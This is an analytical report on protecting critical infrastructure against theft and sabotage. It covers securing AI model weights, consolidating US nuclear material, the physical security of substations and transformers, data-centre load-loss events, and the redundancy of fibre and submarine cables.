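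Guarding only some of several equal sites can be worthwhile if the attacker does not know which ones are guarded. Levitin and Hausken (2010) study this situation in *Separation in homogeneous systems with independent identical elements*. In the invented six-site case with strong guards, spending 4 units at each of three secretly chosen sites cuts the average loss from 16.7 to 11.4. Guarding more or fewer sites gives a worse result. An attacker who learned which three were guarded would strike one of the others and cause the full loss of 16.7.

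*Protection vs. separation in parallel non-homogeneous systems* (Hausken and Levitin, 2009) shows that when parts differ in value, splitting a system with two types of part can help the defender only if the defender does better against the attacker at one type and worse at the other. An owner who guards the campus and leaves the five small sites open accepts a weaker position at the small sites in exchange for a stronger one at the campus.

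### Secrets and services

Companies that train AI also have to keep their models' weights secret. These are the parameters that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model. In a 2024 report on securing weights, RAND, an American research institute, called them the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation's work.

Extra copies make a secret easier to steal but can make a service harder to stop. A secret is a weakest-link system, because a thief needs only one copy, while a service that can run from any copy is a best-shot system, because a saboteur has to stop them all. Suppose a thief and a saboteur each have a 5 per cent chance of success at each site, and the sites are independent. Going from one site to four raises the chance that someone steals the secret from 5 to 18.5 per cent, and cuts the chance that the service stops from 5 per cent to less than one in 100,000.

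Protecting a model from loss can conflict with protecting it from theft, even at a company with one campus. Engineers save checkpoints so they can restart a training run, and each checkpoint contains a full copy of the unfinished model. Keeping one in another city protects the work against a fire but gives thieves a second place to steal the model from. Encryption helps protect stored copies, because a thief would also need the key. It helps less while a model is in use, because the processors have to be able to read it.

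The speaker in *Security*, a talk that the research group FAR.AI published, says that model weights sometimes still sit on researchers' own hardware and laptops. The speaker expects developers increasingly to keep weights only in data centres, which would reduce the number of places that hold them.

Renting space at more sites means sharing buildings with more tenants. In colocation, several companies rent space in one building and share its power and cooling. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, say that colocation accounts for more than 90 per cent of public data centres and roughly a fifth of the world's computing capacity. They warn that a hostile tenant could get close enough to a rival's machines to spy or tamper, and that landlords rarely reveal who the other tenants are. An owner who spreads computing by renting may therefore gain redundancy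 but lose secrecy.

How many copies to keep depends on how much a theft or a complete stoppage would cost. Suppose that each site has a 1 per cent chance of a theft in a year and a 5 per cent chance that a saboteur disables it. A second site raises the chance of a theft by 0.99 percentage points and cuts the chance of a complete stoppage by 4.75 points, so it is worth having if a stoppage would cost more than about a fifth as much as a theft. A third site adds almost the same risk of theft but cuts the chance of a stoppage by only 0.24 points, so it is worth having only if a stoppage would cost more than four times as much as a theft. With these invented figures, an owner who feared both losses about equally would choose two sites.

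### Weapons-grade nuclear material

The US Department of Energy has tried concentrating its nuclear material at fewer sites. In 2007 it stored special nuclear material, the plutonium and uranium that can be used in weapons, at ten sites in eight states, according to *Securing U.S. Nuclear Material* (GAO, 2007), a report by Congress's audit office. It planned to keep Category I material, the most dangerous class, at only five. In January 2008 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2008), which runs the department's weapons programme, said there was "too much nuclear weapons material stored at too many different sites".

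Security costs were the main reason. Every site with this material had to be able to defeat the department's design basis threat, and several revisions to that threat since September 2001 had greatly increased the cost. The department expected to spend $464 million on securing and storing Category I and II material at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California from 2007 to 2014. Security upgrades and continued storage of plutonium at Hanford, in Washington state, would cost $831 million through 2018, while secure transport of the surplus plutonium to the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, which already stored some, would cost about $116 million.

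GAO also gives an example of a small quantity of material triggering the full fixed cost. NNSA wanted to keep about 45 kilograms of uranium-233 and move it to another of its facilities. That amount counted as Category I, so any site that took it would have to meet all of that category's costly security requirements.

Consolidation went slowly at first. After nearly two years, the committee in charge had drafted only two of its eight plans. It had three chairs in 2005, and officials were unsure who could approve the plans. The law also barred shipments of plutonium to Savannah River until Congress had received a plan for disposing of it. Planners at Hanford had prepared to send plutonium in a form that Savannah River had no plans to store.

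The department emptied Sandia's store in 2008 and finished removing Category I and II material from Livermore in September 2012, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Special nuclear material removed from Livermore* (2012). NNSA estimated the saving at about $40 million a year, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *NNSA Completes Removal of High Security Special Nuclear Material from LLNL*. That is roughly 70 per cent of the average cost the department had forecast. A saving smaller than the full cost is plausible because Livermore kept a small quantity of material, but the government made both estimates itself, in advance.

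NNSA has also concentrated protection within sites. The agency's *The West End Protected Area Reduction Project is Complete* (2026) describes how it cut the high-security area at Y-12, a uranium plant in Tennessee, by about 70 acres (28 hectares). NNSA expects to save $300 million to $500 million because workers can clean up old buildings outside the new boundary without special clearances. Congressional staff told ENR, a construction magazine, that costs inside the fence of a Category I facility are four to six times those outside.

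NNSA, however, is now partly reversing the consolidation at Livermore. In May 2026 it decided to raise the laboratory's plutonium building from Category III to Category II. NNSA's *Amended Record of Decision for the Site-Wide Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) attributes the decision to a shortage of plutonium research capacity. The site will gain about 245 staff, and plutonium shipments will rise from 22 to 40 a year. At $150,000 a job, the figure assumed earlier for guards, those staff would cost about $37 million a year, nearly as much as NNSA expected to save by removing the material in 2012. Some of them will do research rather than security work, so the two sums are not strictly comparable. The decision still shows that consolidation can remove capacity that the owner later wants back.

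Surplus plutonium is unusually well suited to being kept in one place, because nobody needs it from day to day. A second store would give thieves another target without making anything more reliable. GAO also lists sabotage that scatters radioactive material among the dangers, but a second store does not help against that either. Model weights are as tempting to thieves, but customers use the models every minute, so the owner cannot simply lock the weights away.

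### Data centres designed to keep secrets

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes special buildings for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. The buildings would meet Security Level 5, which *SL5 Standard for AI Security* defines as security that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber powers. The design divides the computers into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check the protocols that connect the parts.

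RAND believes that companies could build such centres with proven technology. But the centres would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, making them unsuitable for most commercial work. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

Security engineers usually pursue three goals: confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (they cannot alter the data) and availability (the system keeps running). In its summary of the design, RAND promises confidentiality and integrity and names theft, manipulation and misuse as the dangers, but does not mention availability or sabotage. Restricted access would keep out some saboteurs as well as thieves, but a data diode does not help when the power fails. This gap matters most in emergency response, where a stoppage could easily do more harm than a theft. With the invented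 figures for theft and sabotage above, such a service would need at least two sites.

IAPS warns that hostile states may want to steal AI companies' work or sabotage systems that armies and industry rely on, but none of its four recommendations concerns guards or spare capacity. It recommends a security standard and asks governments to fund research on chips that leak less information, safer supply chains and ways to stop thieves copying weights out of a data centre. It argues that weights are easier to defend than ideas because nobody can memorise terabyte-sized files and thieves would struggle to move them unnoticed. This favours keeping weights in a few places with few exits.

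Two of IAPS's recommendations could also help against sabotage. The first is that governments find out which components come from China and shift to more trusted suppliers. IAPS is concerned about tampering with power and cooling equipment as well as chips. The second is that AI companies and governments share information about cyber incidents and near misses. If they also shared reports of physical intrusions, owners would have a better idea of how often saboteurs try.

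IAPS suggested that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write the standard. In July 2026 NIST published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, which examines threats and gaps and offers basic recommendations but is not a standard. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that the most widely used security standards were not written with AI training in mind.

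Owners can decide which losses they most want to prevent without waiting for a standard. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) apply system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to defending an AI data centre against a hostile state. Analysts using STPA first list the losses the owner cannot accept, then look for ways to prevent them. An owner who lists stolen weights and a week without service as separate losses can work out how many sites to guard against each. Comer and Young caution that refining the results accurately takes experts in the subject.

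## Substations, transformers and backup power

A data-centre owner that knows which losses it cannot accept may still depend on equipment that belongs to the electricity grid. The United States has more than 50,000 high-voltage substations, according to NC SPIN's *Federal-state task force grapples with grid protection*, which quotes James Robb, then head of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). NERC writes the reliability rules for the American grid.

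When one of these substations fails, usually only the town or business park it supplies loses power. But a few stations join so many major lines that losing one can black out a much wider area. The power flowing through such a station shifts at once to the remaining lines. If one of those overloads, its protective switches disconnect it, which pushes still more power onto the others. The blackout of August 2003, which cut power to both New York and Cleveland, spread in this way.

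A substation that supplies one AI campus may therefore matter enormously to the campus and hardly at all to the grid.

### Why large transformers are slow to replace

Manufacturers build most large transformers for the voltages and layout of a particular station. The biggest weigh several hundred tonnes and need special transport. Few factories can make them. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's article *Data Centers at Risk* (November 2025) reports that only two American plants can make the large units needed by data centres important to defence, and that China makes more than 70 per cent of the world's transformer steel. It says delivery times have grown from under a year to more than four years, but elsewhere gives the current wait as more than two years. Its figures use data from 2023 and 2024, so they are only a rough guide.

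Such a long wait makes preparing for repairs more valuable. Suppose a site depends on a single transformer that takes 104 weeks to replace. Guards who stop 72 per cent of attacks, like those at the invented data centre, cut the average loss per attack from 104 weeks of supply to 29. A spare that engineers can install in six weeks cuts the loss to six weeks, even if every attack succeeds. With both, the average loss is less than two weeks. Once the spare is in use, though, losing it would start the two-year wait again.

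### Attacks on the grid in California, North Carolina and Berlin

In April 2013 an attack on the Metcalf substation in California damaged 17 transformers. Repairs took 27 days and cost about $15 million, but the utility rerouted power and avoided a blackout. The Congressional Research Service's *NERC Standards for Bulk Power Physical Security* (2018) calls the attack a turning point for the American power industry, because it led to the first mandatory standard for the physical security of the grid.

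On 3 December 2022 an attack put two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, out of service and cut off about 42,000 customers in cold weather, Robb told federal regulators in April 2023. Operators also had to power down five undamaged substations. The utility took about four days to restore supply to everyone.

The extensive damage at Metcalf went almost unnoticed, while the loss of two smaller stations in Moore County left tens of thousands of people without heating or light. The main difference was that the grid around Metcalf had another way to deliver the power.

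Berlin suffered two attacks within four months. The first, on 9 September 2025, cut power to about 50,000 homes and businesses, some of them for around 60 hours. Those affected included companies and research institutes at the Adlershof technology park. The group that claimed the attack named the park as its target.

The second, on 3 January 2026, was the attack on power cables mentioned earlier. Roughly 45,400 households lost power, according to *Steglitz-Zehlendorf* (2026), a notice from the city's grid operator, Stromnetz Berlin, and 24,700 were still without it three days later. By then the operator had reconnected all 74 affected care facilities, according to its notice *Power supply restored to more households and businesses* (2026). Supply returned to the whole area on 7 January.

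Stromnetz Berlin told the city government that it had added security at its most critical points after the September attack, and that the installation hit in January had also had physical protection. The Berlin Senate's *Härtung der kritischen Infrastruktur* (2026), a written answer to a member of the city's parliament, reports both statements. The operator has an interest in showing that it took precautions, but even if its account is accurate, they did not prevent four days without power.

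The grid also met the usual engineering rule for redundancy, n−1, which requires that the network can lose any one important line or component without overloading the rest. The Berlin Senate points out that n−1 does not require the remaining lines to follow a different route. Two cables on the same route can satisfy the rule and still fail together, another example of common-cause failure.

Several years ago, Stromnetz Berlin changed its planning rules so that new main cables run on separate routes, or at different heights along the same route. However, the operator makes this change only when it replaces or extends cables, and its network is more than 35,000 kilometres long. Different heights also protect less well than separate routes, because an event that destroys everything at one spot would still break both cables.

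The full cost of the January attack was still unknown a month later. The Berlin Senate's *Linksterroristischer Anschlag auf die Berliner Stromversorgung* (2026) lists about €200,000 of damage to building equipment at the Free University and more than €100,000 of direct damage at the Helmholtz-Zentrum Berlin, a research centre. It gives no figure for spoiled laboratory samples or lost research time, and the grid operator had not yet calculated its repair costs.

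Repairs also created new things to guard. The city's economics ministry spent nearly €20,000 guarding cable routes and emergency generators. The police watched other installations until a private firm took over on 17 January.

These four attacks are unusual. American utilities reported almost 1,700 physical security incidents in 2022, according to Robb, up 10.5 per cent on the year before. He told the task force described by NC SPIN that only about 5 per cent of such incidents affect the grid, which would be about 85 that year. In February 2023 law enforcement stopped what might have been a much larger attack, a plot against five substations around Baltimore whose planners hoped to cut off power to most of the city.

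### How CIP-014 chooses what to protect

CIP-014, the standard that followed Metcalf, concentrates protection on stations whose loss could make the grid unstable (unable to hold its voltage or keep its generators in step), break it into unplanned pieces (uncontrolled separation), or cause a cascade of failures like the one in 2003.

A company that owns transmission lines first works out which of its stations it has to study. These include any station that operates at 500 kilovolts (kV) or more, and any station between 200 and 499 kV that connects to at least three others and whose lines score more than 3,000 points in total. Each line of 200 to 299 kV scores 700, and each line of 300 to 499 kV scores 1,300. For example, a station joined to three others by one 345 kV line each scores 3,900 and needs a study, while a station joined to four others by one 230 kV line each scores 2,800 and does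 not.

The owner then uses a computer model of the grid to simulate the loss of each of these stations. A station is critical if its loss would have one of the three effects. Owners that have found a critical station must repeat the study at least every 30 months, and other owners at least every 60 months.

Someone independent of the owner must check the result within 90 days. If the checker recommends adding a station to the list or removing one, the owner must do so or record its technical reasons for refusing. If another company runs the control centre that operates a critical station, the owner must tell that company the station is critical.

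After this check, the owner assesses the threats to each critical station. The owner's security plan is due within 120 days of the check and must include a timetable for any building work. It must also cover deterring, detecting and delaying an attacker, and calling in the police. A second outside reviewer then examines the assessment and the plan. Unlike the rules for nuclear plants, CIP-014 does not set a design basis threat or a minimum number of guards, so two owners with similar stations may protect them quite differently.

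NERC's inspections found problems at the start of this process. Robb told the regulators that owners carried out the studies inconsistently and that some could not justify their decisions. An owner that wrongly clears a station does not have to write a security plan for it.

A revised version, CIP-014-4, is meant to correct this. *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2026), from Ontario's grid operator, IESO, says owners would have to document their methods and model both the first moments after a loss and the state in which the grid settles. They would also have to consider stations close to one another when they study an attack. This partly answers the objection to ranked lists of assets, since two stations may each look unimportant until both are lost. NERC's board adopted the new version in June 2026, and on 28 July NERC asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC)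 for the required approval.

The revision does not widen the range of stations that owners must study. The Secure the Grid Coalition (2023), an American campaign group, had asked for a wider range in its comments to FERC. It called an upgrade "long overdue" and said that the choice of stations should at least follow the models that regional grid operators use to run and plan the system. Moore County is a good example for the group, because an attack there left tens of thousands of people without power for days but never threatened the wider grid.

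NERC replied that CIP-014 exists to prevent failures that spread. Robb said the standard already covered every 500 kV station and the overwhelming majority of 345 kV stations, and that NERC's analysis had found no others whose loss could set off a wider collapse. He also opposed a uniform minimum level of protection for all stations, because local risks differ and some utilities can restore supply quickly with spares or mobile equipment. Owners may still protect other stations if their price regulators let them recover the cost.

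Robb said that cameras alone could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and that utilities had reported spending $10 million to $15 million on substation security, but he did not make clear whether the larger figure was for a single substation. If it was, the same protection at 50,000 substations would cost at least $500 billion. The American Security Project estimates that AI data centres need an extra $2 billion of physical and cyber defences by 2030. At the same price per station, that sum would protect no more than 200 substations.

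For the grid as a whole, NERC's position is sound. The budget goes to the stations where a successful attack would do the most harm, much as it would under a minmax allocation. But the test measures only the effect on the grid, not the importance of what the station supplies, so a substation whose only important customer is a $10 billion AI campus may not count as critical. FERC could add the few stations like this without requiring minimum protection at all 50,000. Until it does, the campus owner has to persuade the utility to protect the station, pay for the work itself or arrange another source of power.

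### Hardening, spares, a second feed and on-site power

An owner worried about a substation can have walls, sensors and cameras installed at it, join a scheme that shares spare transformers, pay for a second grid connection, or generate electricity on site. These measures protect against different losses.

| Response | What it buys | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| **Hardening** | A lower chance of serious damage at one station | The lines outside it and every other station |
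| **Shared spare transformers** | A repair in weeks or months instead of years | Supply during the repair; several losses at once |
| **Second feed** | Little or no interruption if one feed fails | Any route or station that both feeds share; a regional blackout |
| **On-site generation** | Supply for as long as the fuel lasts | Fuel deliveries or the gas pipeline |

Sharing spares saves money because few owners need one at the same time. Suppose ten utilities each have a 5 per cent chance of losing an important transformer in a given year, independently of one another. If each buys its own spare, they need ten. A shared pool of two would run short only if three or more utilities lost a transformer in the same year, a probability of about 1.2 per cent. That figure doesn't hold for coordinated sabotage, because the losses would no longer be independent, and a group that attacked three stations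 in one night would empty the pool.

A spare also has to fit the substation that needs it, so Robb recommends that utilities standardise their substations and critical equipment, which would let one spare serve more places. American utilities have had a scheme for sharing spares since 2006, but members have to give theirs up only after a terrorist attack that leads the president to declare an emergency. The attacks at Metcalf and in Moore County would not have met that condition.

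A second feed protects a data centre better than a spare transformer does, because the servers can keep running. Berlin's experience suggests that the owner should ask for a map of both routes before paying for the second feed.

When grid power fails, a data centre runs on batteries or, at some sites, a heavy spinning flywheel until a diesel engine starts, as NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* explains. How long it can then run depends on its fuel. The Uptime Institute's rating scheme for data centres requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site, and many operators keep enough for one or two days. A site with 48 hours of fuel would have got through most of the first two days of the Moore County outage, but would have needed deliveries to outlast either that outage or Berlin's in January.

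A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre for each kilowatt-hour, so a campus that draws 100 megawatts (MW) needs about 600,000 litres a day, delivered by 20 lorries carrying 30,000 litres each. The owner must therefore consider the security of the tanks, the depot that fills the lorries and the roads between them. A contract with a second supplier does not help much if both suppliers use the same depot.

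During the January outage in Berlin, the grid operator used more than 40 large generators, according to the Berlin Senate. They came from its own stock, from other grid companies in three nearby states, and from the fire brigade, the federal civil protection agency and the army. The fire brigade and the civil protection agency also arranged the fuel supply. A city can borrow generators on this scale when one district has lost power, but it could not expect the same help if its neighbours also needed their generators.

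Some AI campuses continuously generate much of their power from gas, so they don't have to wait for a grid connection. Gas is hard to store on site in large amounts, so the pipeline and its compressor stations also need guarding. Some compressors run on electricity from the grid. In the Texas freeze of February 2021, power cuts stopped some gas equipment, the shortage of gas stopped power stations, and each failure made the other worse. A site with both a grid connection and a gas turbine may therefore have less redundancy than it appears to have.

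Ukraine has used most of these responses together, under attacks far heavier than anything a saboteur could manage. Its engineers have put sandbags and wire cages filled with stones around transformers to stop fragments, and have built reinforced-concrete shelters over some to stop drones. Larger structures meant to withstand missiles are much more expensive and take longer to build. Ukrainian officials say the shelters have saved equipment, but they have published too little for outsiders to work out how many transformers the shelters saved.

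Ukraine has also moved towards smaller generators. By June 2024, it had lost more than 9 gigawatts of generating capacity to Russian attacks, much of it at large power stations. The government then aimed for 1 gigawatt of small gas-fired plants within the year and another 4 gigawatts later. Many small plants force an attacker to hit more targets for the same effect, as Germany's scattered aircraft factories did. The small plants still needed gas, and in October 2025 Russia struck Ukraine's gas production.

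### When data centres leave the grid together

Backup power protects each data centre, but many sites switching to it at once can endanger the grid. Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a failed part on a 230 kV line there led to six brief faults in 82 seconds. Five of them occurred when the line's equipment automatically reconnected it, which utilities often set equipment to do in case a fault has cleared.

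Grid protection handled every fault correctly, but data centres drawing about 1,500 MW disconnected themselves. NERC found that no utility equipment had cut them off. Many of the data centres used a control that counts voltage dips and, after several in quick succession, moves the building to its own power until staff switch it back. About 1,260 MW disconnected at the same moment and stayed off the grid for hours.

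*Data Center Event*, a presentation by a NERC engineer (Bauer, 2025), reports that the lost demand was spread across 25 to 30 substations and about 60 separate connections, the largest of which was only 85 MW. Planners had prepared for a big power station to fail, which leaves the grid short of power, but had not expected so much demand to disappear. Supply exceeded demand, so frequency and voltage rose. Neither reached a dangerous level, but operators had to lower the voltage.

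Another such loss occurred in February 2025. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and the District of Columbia, puts it at about 1,500 MW, while Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* quotes NERC's chief engineer as saying 1,800 MW.

The third event was much bigger. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, another fault on a 230 kV line led data centres drawing about 3,800 MW to switch to backup power, the largest such transfer in PJM's history. PJM, citing the local utility, reported that the first drop alone was 2,970 MW. Demand across PJM's whole territory fell by 3.8 per cent. According to Utility Dive, PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, while NERC's standard allows 30.

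All three events began with equipment faults, and the accounts of them do not mention customers losing online services. But a sabotaged line can produce the same dip in voltage as one that has failed, and the reaction would spread the effect to dozens of buildings that the saboteur never approached. An owner who has placed copies of a service in several buildings in this cluster should not assume that the buildings' power supplies will behave independently.

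In a long blackout, data centres would also depend on the same supply of diesel and drivers. If the sites that left the grid in July 2026 had all stayed on diesel, they would have burned about 23 million litres a day, or some 760 lorry loads, and competed for it with each other and the region's hospitals.

The obvious remedy is to require data centres to stay connected during brief voltage dips, known as a ride-through requirement. In its review of the 2024 event, NERC advised grid companies to obtain models of how large customers respond to faults, study how much demand could disappear at once, and agree how quickly those customers may reconnect, because a sudden return of demand can also destabilise the grid. It did not impose new obligations.

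Binding rules are coming slowly. Utility Dive reports that FERC has ordered NERC to decide which large computing sites must register with it and to finish a first set of standards for them, both by 31 December 2026. A plan for further standards is due by March 2027. NERC does not expect to address ride-through until sometime in 2027, so PJM is considering its own requirements.

That delay matters because new demand keeps connecting, and the amount of demand that left the grid at once grew about two and a half times between July 2024 and July 2026. Owners have reason to resist changes because sensitive controls protect their expensive machines, while the grid bears most of the risk. They could still change some of the settings now. A building that switches to its batteries for a moment and then returns to the grid automatically gives its servers nearly the same protection, without leaving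 grid operators to deal with hours of missing demand.

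## Fibre routes and submarine cables

A utility can build a wall around a substation, but the fibre that carries a data centre's traffic may run for hundreds of kilometres across land and seabed that its owner does not control. Protecting a cable route, like protecting a single site, requires detecting an intruder and getting help there before he finishes. The cost of protecting the route depends largely on how far that help has to travel.

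### Guarding a line

Suppose guards must be able to reach any point on a 500-kilometre route within 10 minutes, driving at 60 kilometres an hour. They can cover 10 kilometres in either direction, so the route needs a post every 20 kilometres, or 25 posts. With two people on duty at each post and 4.2 staff for every round-the-clock position, that requires 25 × 2 × 4.2 = 210 staff, nearly four times the 55-person force described earlier for a nuclear plant. At $150,000 a job, they would cost $31.5 million a year. Halving the response time to five minutes would double the number of posts and the cost.

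Even this force would protect the cable only if sensors along the whole route raised the alarm and the attacker then needed more than ten minutes to reach and cut it. A cable in open country has few barriers to delay him that long.

The owner could spend the money on a second route instead. If laying fibre costs $60,000 a kilometre (an invented figure), another 500 kilometres would cost $30 million once, less than the guards cost in a year. Suppose accidents cut each route once a year and crews take 12 hours to repair each cut. Each route is then out of service 0.14 per cent of the time, and if the routes fail independently, both are out together for an average of about one minute a year. Halving the repair time on both routes cuts the joint outage to a quarter, or about 15 seconds.

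This calculation fails if a group cuts both routes on the same night, and the owner then has to wait the full 12 hours. France has had two such attacks. On 27 April 2022 saboteurs cut long-distance cables at several places around Paris, and users in cities including Lyon, Lille and Strasbourg lost their internet connections or had very slow ones. Operators restored most services the same day. On 29 July 2024, during the Paris Olympics, cuts in at least six French départements disrupted several operators' fixed and mobile services, but the effects were mostly local because much of the traffic could take other routes. Spare routes and repair crews limited the losses in both cases. To do the same, guards would have had to cover most of the country's long-distance network.

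### Two providers, two cables and two routes

A data centre with two connections may still depend on a single trench. Using two providers protects against one company's bankruptcy or a software fault, but both may rent fibre in the same cable. Using two cables protects against a fault in one, but both may share a duct or cross a river on the same bridge. Only physically separate routes keep the data centre connected after a cut anywhere along one of them, and even these may end at the same exchange.

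Providers also move traffic from one cable to another, for example after a merger, so routes that were separate when the owner signed the contract may not stay separate. The contract should require the provider to give notice before changing a route.

Durairajan, Barford and colleagues (2015) mapped long-distance fibre in the United States in *InterTubes* and found that companies commonly shared conduits, the tubes or trenches that hold fibre. They started with maps from nine companies that gave the exact positions of their cables, then added 11 companies whose maps showed little more than which cities they connected. Public records such as permits, environmental reports and leases helped them fill in the missing routes and work out which companies used the same conduit. The finished map had 273 towns and cities and 542 conduits.

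Almost 90 per cent of the conduits carried fibre for at least two of the 20 companies, 53.5 per cent carried it for at least four, and twelve conduits carried it for more than 17. The real amount of sharing was probably greater than the map showed. In 4.9 million traces of internet traffic, one conduit with 18 known users appeared to carry traffic for another 13 companies.

These figures show how many companies one cut could affect, but not how long their customers would be offline. Durairajan and colleagues did not try to calculate how many cuts would split the network, partly because their map was incomplete. They thought a split was very unlikely because traffic could also travel by submarine cable.

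Researchers found that, for the 12 most heavily shared conduits, a company could get nearly all the available reduction in sharing by adding just one or two existing conduits that it did not already use. But public policy often encourages sharing. Under "dig once" rules, several companies lay fibre together while a road is open, which saves money but makes it more likely that a single event will damage all their cables.

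Companies have laid a great deal of fibre since 2015, so the percentages may have changed. A later worldwide map, iGDB (2022), on which Barford also worked, estimates many land routes from the positions of roads and railways, so it is less useful for finding out whether two companies share a duct. Better public maps are hard to produce because companies keep the information to themselves. Donelan's *Re: Academic Paper* (2015), a post to a network operators' mailing list, quotes Rod Beck of the cable company Hibernia Networks complaining that the industry treats virtually everything as proprietary. This secrecy keeps maps from saboteurs, but it can also prevent a customer from discovering that two connections share a trench. A provider can avoid this by showing the customer its map in confidence.

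### Extra links and hubs

The engineer Paul Baran studied a military version of this problem at RAND in the early 1960s. In *On Distributed Communications Networks* (1962), he considered how a network could keep working after an enemy had destroyed many widely separated stations at once. In *On Distributed Communications* (1964), he compared hierarchical networks with distributed ones, in which each station connects to several neighbours. According to a later summary, also titled *On Distributed Communications Networks* (2015), he measured survivability as the percentage of stations that survive an attack and can still reach the largest group of survivors.

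Baran called the number of links per station the redundancy level. A line of stations has a level of about 1. If an attack destroys 30 per cent of its stations at random, the line breaks into pieces that are on average just over three stations long. At level 3 a typical station has six neighbours, because each link joins two stations. The chance that a surviving station loses all six is 0.3⁶, or about 1 in 1,400.

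Baran found that a redundancy level of 3 or 4 was enough for most surviving stations to keep communicating after heavy losses. He later recalled in History of Computer Communications that a network became this robust once it was about 15 to 20 stations wide and had about three times the minimum number of links.

Baran noted that the benefit of extra links grows exponentially only if planners choose them so that a disturbance affects each one more or less independently. Cables from eighteen companies that share one conduit do not meet that condition, even if network diagrams show them as separate links.

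Many networks also have a few hubs with far more connections than other stations. In 2000 the physicists Albert, Jeong and Barabási showed that such networks withstand random failures well but break up quickly if an attacker removes the hubs. For example, if 100 stations communicate only through one hub, a random failure of one of the 101 has about a 1 per cent chance of hitting the hub, while an attacker who knows the network can hit it every time.

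Albert and colleagues applied their result to the internet. Doyle, Willinger and colleagues objected in 2005 that the routers with the most connections are usually near the edge of the network, where they gather customers' lines, so losing one would cut off those customers without splitting the backbone. This is a good objection for individual routers, but routers that look separate on a diagram may be in the same building, where a saboteur can disable them together.

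### Where cables meet

Cables come together at telephone exchanges, at buildings where network companies connect to one another, and at landing stations where submarine cables reach the shore. Concentrated protection makes sense again at these points. The guards from the 25 two-person posts on the 500-kilometre route could instead protect 25 such buildings, where walls and locked doors would delay an intruder while more help arrived.

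On 25 December 2020 a bomb exploded outside an AT&T exchange in Nashville, Tennessee. The FBI concluded that the bomber had acted to end his own life, so the case is better evidence of what happens when an exchange is lost than of sabotage. WHYY's *Nashville bombing spotlights vulnerable voice, data networks* reports that telephone and data services failed over hundreds of miles. Interruptions in 66 emergency-call districts lasted more than 97 hours, according to Tennessee Outlook's *Tennessee board details impact of Christmas bombing on 911 systems* (2021). CHDS's *2020 Nashville bombing* records that air traffic controllers also lost communications, which temporarily grounded all flights at Nashville's airport.

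The exchange did not lose service until hours after the blast, when its backup generators had stopped, WHYY reports. A fire forced an evacuation, and crews later pumped more than three feet (about a metre) of water out of the basement. *SAFECOM and NCSWIC Release Communications Dependencies Case Study* (Lawson, 2022) reports that AT&T could not enter the building to restore services while investigators were working at the crime scene. The company's local managers later told officials that crime-scene rules needed to allow for repairs to emergency communications, according to Route Fifty's *Communications board digs into Christmas bombing outage* (2021).

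Temporary equipment restored some services sooner. AT&T had seven mobile masts with satellite links working within 24 hours, according to the FirstNet Authority, which oversees a national network for the emergency services. Nearly all of that network's affected users had service again within 48 hours.

Guards inside the exchange would probably have made little difference. More space between the building and the street could have reduced the damage, and a second exchange able to take over emergency calls could have kept that service working. Backup power that could withstand fire and flooding might have kept the exchange running longer. An agreement with the police about access would cost far less than any of these measures and could shorten the outage after almost any attack.

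### Submarine cables in the Baltic

Submarine cables often fail without any sabotage. The International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body, estimates that 150 to 200 faults occur worldwide each year. Fishing gear and ships' anchors cause about 70 to 80 per cent of them. Most of the others come from earthquakes and other natural events, abrasion or faulty equipment. Users seldom notice, because operators switch the traffic to other cables.

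Since 2023, ships dragging their anchors have caused a series of incidents in the Baltic that many officials first suspected were sabotage.

| Incident | Damage | Position on intent, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **October 2023, *Newnew Polar Bear*** | Gas pipeline and telecoms cables | No ruling; prosecutors dropped the damage charge |
| **November 2024, *Yi Peng 3*** | Two telecoms cables | Swedish investigators found no evidence of intent but could not rule it out |
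| **December 2024, *Eagle S*** | One power cable and four telecoms cables | Appeal court sent the case back for trial |
| **January 2025, *Vezhen*** | One telecoms cable | Swedish authorities judged it an accident |
| **December 2025, *Fitburg*** | Two telecoms cables | Court convicted two of the crew; the captain plans to appeal |

Together these ships damaged about a dozen telecoms cables, equivalent to roughly 3 per cent of the faults the industry would expect worldwide in that period.

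The *Eagle S* broke the most cables, but the effects on internet users were small. The telecoms company Elisa lost three international connections, but its security chief told the court that customers had hardly been affected, according to the *Judgment of the District Court of Helsinki in the Eagle S case* (2025). Cinia, which lost the only direct cable between Finland and Germany, also reported minor effects and announced within two weeks that it had repaired the cable.

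The power cable, EstLink 2, was out of service for about six months (Martin, 2026, *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks*). Its owners claimed €55.3 million for repairs, more than 190 times the €287,000 that Elisa sought in damages. The gas pipeline damaged in 2023 also took about six months to return to service and cost more than $41 million to repair (The Maritime Executive, 2026, *Trial to Begin for Chinese Captain Charged with Damaging Baltic Pipeline*). The loss of EstLink 2 caused no blackout in Finland, but the slow repair left the grid less able to cope with another failure. A data-centre owner who depends on a submarine power link should therefore worry more about that link than about any single telecoms cable.

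### What courts and investigators found about intent

The strongest finding of intent concerns the *Fitburg*. In November 2026 the Helsinki District Court sentenced the ship's captain to three years and six months in prison and its boatswain to two years and ten months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian captain among 2 crew found guilty by Finnish court* (2026). The court found that both men must have known the anchor was dragging. The crew had raised the anchor before leaving St Petersburg, and its securing mechanism was working.

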